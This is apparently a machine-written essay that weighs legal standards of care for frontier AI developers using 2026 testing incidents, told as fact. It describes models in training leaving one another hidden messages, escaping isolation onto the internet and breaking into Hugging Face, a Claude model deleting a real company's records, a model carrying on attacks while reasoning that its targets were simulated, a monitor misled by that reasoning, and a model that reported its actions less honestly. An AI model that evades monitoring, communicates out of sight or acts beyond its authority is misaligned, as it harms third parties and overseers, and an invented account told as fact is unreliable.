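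OpenAI had early warnings. In May, models in training began leaving one another messages in a shared software service, and before the end of the month an internal team noticed both the messages and prohibited internet access. In early July the models' activity knocked the service out. The people who handled the outage did not realise what the messages meant, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests. The models found a new way to communicate and got back onto the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some models began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

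Anthropic's models did not have to break out of their test environment to reach the internet. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published the paper had not noticed anything. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company's database and, as Anthropic later added, deleted records.

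Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it withdrew that view and now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google does not consider its own case misalignment and says that its model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Given Anthropic's findings, Google's diagnosis deserves some caution.

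### What each level would have required of the testers

At the level of the accepted rules, a tester who tells a model that it is offline should check that it is. Anthropic lists a careful check of every path to the internet among the precautions that could have prevented its incidents. Anthropic, Google and Meta could answer that they relied on a specialist contractor. Relying on a contractor is a reasonable way to divide work, but a weak excuse for skipping a check that takes little effort when the model is skilled at hacking and will run with its safeguards off.

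OpenAI has a better defence at this level, at least at first. It had tested its isolation, and the models got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The defence weakens after late May, because by then its own staff had seen a model online. Most engineers would want to understand such an event before resuming the tests.

The state of technology would also have required live monitoring. OpenAI can hardly call that impractical, because it already used software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct on many training runs and most internal coding work, though not on these tests. It later found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But monitoring would not have solved everything. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, run on the old transcripts, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the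 model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

The strictest standard would require a tester to assume that unknown flaws exist. For tests without safeguards, that probably means using machines with no physical route to the internet. This is possible but makes the tests less realistic, and a test that underestimates a model can also lead to deaths later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the UK institute chose realistic tests to find out whether criminals could misuse the models. Under the strictest standard, the institute would have had to show that internet access was necessary and that it could stop a model that went too far.

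### Whether a shared failure is an excuse

Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse before it confirmed its incident. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can be careless, so the number of labs with lapses would not excuse any of them.

It is also doubtful that these companies shared a custom. Anthropic, Google and Meta all used Irregular, which told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" problem as Anthropic's, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). One contractor's mistake affecting several companies does not show that each independently judged the precaution unnecessary. Anthropic believed that the machines were offline, so it had not decided to leave the connection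 open, and its own plan called for the precaution that failed.

Whether the check was an accepted rule depends on which practitioners count. The developers' best argument is that it cannot have been one if so many capable companies missed it. Few people who evaluate AI models may have made the check routinely, but keeping dangerous software away from the internet is an old task in computer security, and courts should look to the people who know that task. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" at these stakes and blamed the industry's testing norms, which is close to Judge Hand's reasoning.

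The date of a test also matters. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, so anyone who ran similar tests afterwards without checking the connection had a warning that testers in January or May lacked.

### Which level should apply

The lowest level of care would give developers the most certainty. A small company could look up what most of its competitors do and know what the law expects. This works in the building trade, where thousands of engineers have used the same methods for decades. In frontier AI, "most practitioners" may mean seven companies out of twelve, and the leading ones disagree, so a judge would have no accepted view to apply. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted its own measures were good enough to carry on.

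The state of technology suits most of the measures in the table better. It requires only workable measures at a proportionate cost, and it becomes stricter without a vote. Once one company has shown that monitoring catches a runaway test, the others have to use it or justify leaving it out. The reasons for caution about industry custom also support this level, especially the fact that strangers bear much of the risk.

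Its weakness is that a developer could adopt every workable measure and still create a serious danger. If the best available alignment test misses one dangerous model in ten, a developer that runs it has done all the testing that the state of technology requires. That is acceptable for a model that might give bad tax advice, but much harder to accept for one that could help to kill thousands of people who never used it and whom no damages could compensate. This is the main argument for the highest level, which allows a developer to go ahead only if its precautions are sufficient as well as the best available.

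### The comparison with nuclear power

Kierans and colleagues consider civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI. An accident in either industry could cause more damage than any company can pay for. They note that a nuclear operator stays liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate, and they would apply the same principle to developers whose models criminals misuse. They also draw a lesson from Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where researchers found that officials and companies followed formal procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". OpenAI's missed warning looks more like poor communication than deliberate neglect, but in both cases someone had information that should have led to action and did not.

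The analogy is weaker in other respects. Kierans and colleagues concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem less clear than those of nuclear energy. Reactor engineers can study how pipes and valves fail, whereas a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Refusing a reactor licence removes that reactor's danger, but if Germany refused to license a model, a foreign company could still release a similar one that criminals could use against Germans. The United States also caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues think a cap could reward AI developers that document their safety work well, but it would leave strangers with the losses above the limit.

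These differences are good reasons not to copy nuclear law as a whole, but they do not show that AI deserves a lower level of care. If nobody can estimate a risk well, an applicant will find it harder to show that an accident is practically impossible, and the judges in the *Kalkar* decision did not treat incomplete knowledge as a reason to relax the standard.

### When no method can show that a model is safe

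The refusal rule has the most difficult consequence. It requires an authority to deny a licence if a necessary precaution does not exist yet. Suppose scientists agreed that nobody should release a model with Astra's hacking ability without proof that it will not attack on its own initiative. Because no current method can provide that proof, the highest level of care, applied literally, would forbid the release.

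Simple statistics show how far away such proof is. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each task, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, a developer needs enough clean tests to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes roughly

n = 3 / p

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use without the model recognising them as tests. Recognition was a problem when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but they did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

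The rule would not stop all AI development. A developer can also show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which was METR's main reason for agreeing that Anthropic's risk was low in July, or that outside controls would contain a misbehaving model. OpenAI relied partly on such controls when it decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This is OpenAI's own test, and it seems easier to pass than practical impossibility. An authority applying the highest level of care might well have refused approval.

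Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a sensible authority would permit training in stages. The Kalkar reactor's first permit, for example, covered only part of the construction. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it held back its largest training run and used smaller ones to check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new security rules.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

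On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions honestly. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

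The state of technology could have required the same decision. GPT-6.1's predecessor was capable and did better on these tests, which showed that a safer design was workable. OpenAI would have had to argue that the new model's benefits justified its worse results. The highest level would have required an authority to investigate further and ask whether the predecessor should also be kept off the market, since doing better than GPT-6.1 does not make it safe.

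The decision also shows that withholding a finished model is practicable, at least for a company that already has another one to sell. A competitor that released a model after similar results would have to explain why it could not wait. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing threshold and judged the result, and it could lower the threshold next time. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but objects that a private business should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A legal duty would matter most for a company under more financial pressure than OpenAI was that month.

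### Letting the level rise with the possible harm

Legislators do not have to choose one level for everything a developer does. They could tie the level to the worst harm that a model might plausibly cause:

| Worst plausible harm | Level of care | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited and reversible | Accepted rules of technology | A coding model deletes files that the user has backed up |
| Serious harm to people or businesses | State of technology | A model gives dangerous medical advice or enters a company's systems |
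| Mass casualties, or a loss of control that nobody can reverse | State of science and technology | A model can attack well-protected critical systems without human help |

The German Federal Constitutional Court held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the consequences become more serious, but it applied this idea within the highest level of care and did not use it to choose between levels. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar approach by scholars who would match each type of liability rule to the kind of harm it handles best. Aviation regulators already require more checks of software whose failure could bring down an aircraft than of software whose failure would only inconvenience the crew.

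A scheme of this kind would have treated the 2026 tests as dangerous work because the models' abilities were real, even though the targets were meant to be fictional. Anthropic similarly now thinks that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

The boundaries between tiers are open to dispute, but they are easier to test than "reasonable care". OpenAI's highest hacking level, for example, covers a model that can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many", but they can test which systems a model can exploit. A greater worry is that a developer could keep its model in a lower tier by testing it badly. The law could prevent this by putting any new frontier model in the top tier until competent tests show that it belongs in a lower one.

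Strict rules also slow useful work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities at first. During each month of delay, flaws that defenders could have found with the model's help stay open. The highest level of care, read literally, leaves out this loss because it covers only the danger of going ahead. An authority should be able to consider this loss when withholding a model would endanger lives, and could approve limited access for defenders before a general release.

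The scheme might also favour large companies, since few start-ups could afford to search for incidents on the scale that Anthropic did. But a start-up would have far fewer transcripts to search. Its duties would also depend on what its model can do, so a small developer with a modest model would stay in a lower tier. Governments could fund the tests it needs to prove that it belongs there.

Developers that publish their weights would have the most difficulty. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking abilities soon. Nobody can recall published weights, so the highest level of care would in practice forbid developers from publishing the weights of top-tier models. Some affected companies would be small, but exempting them would leave strangers exposed to the same danger.
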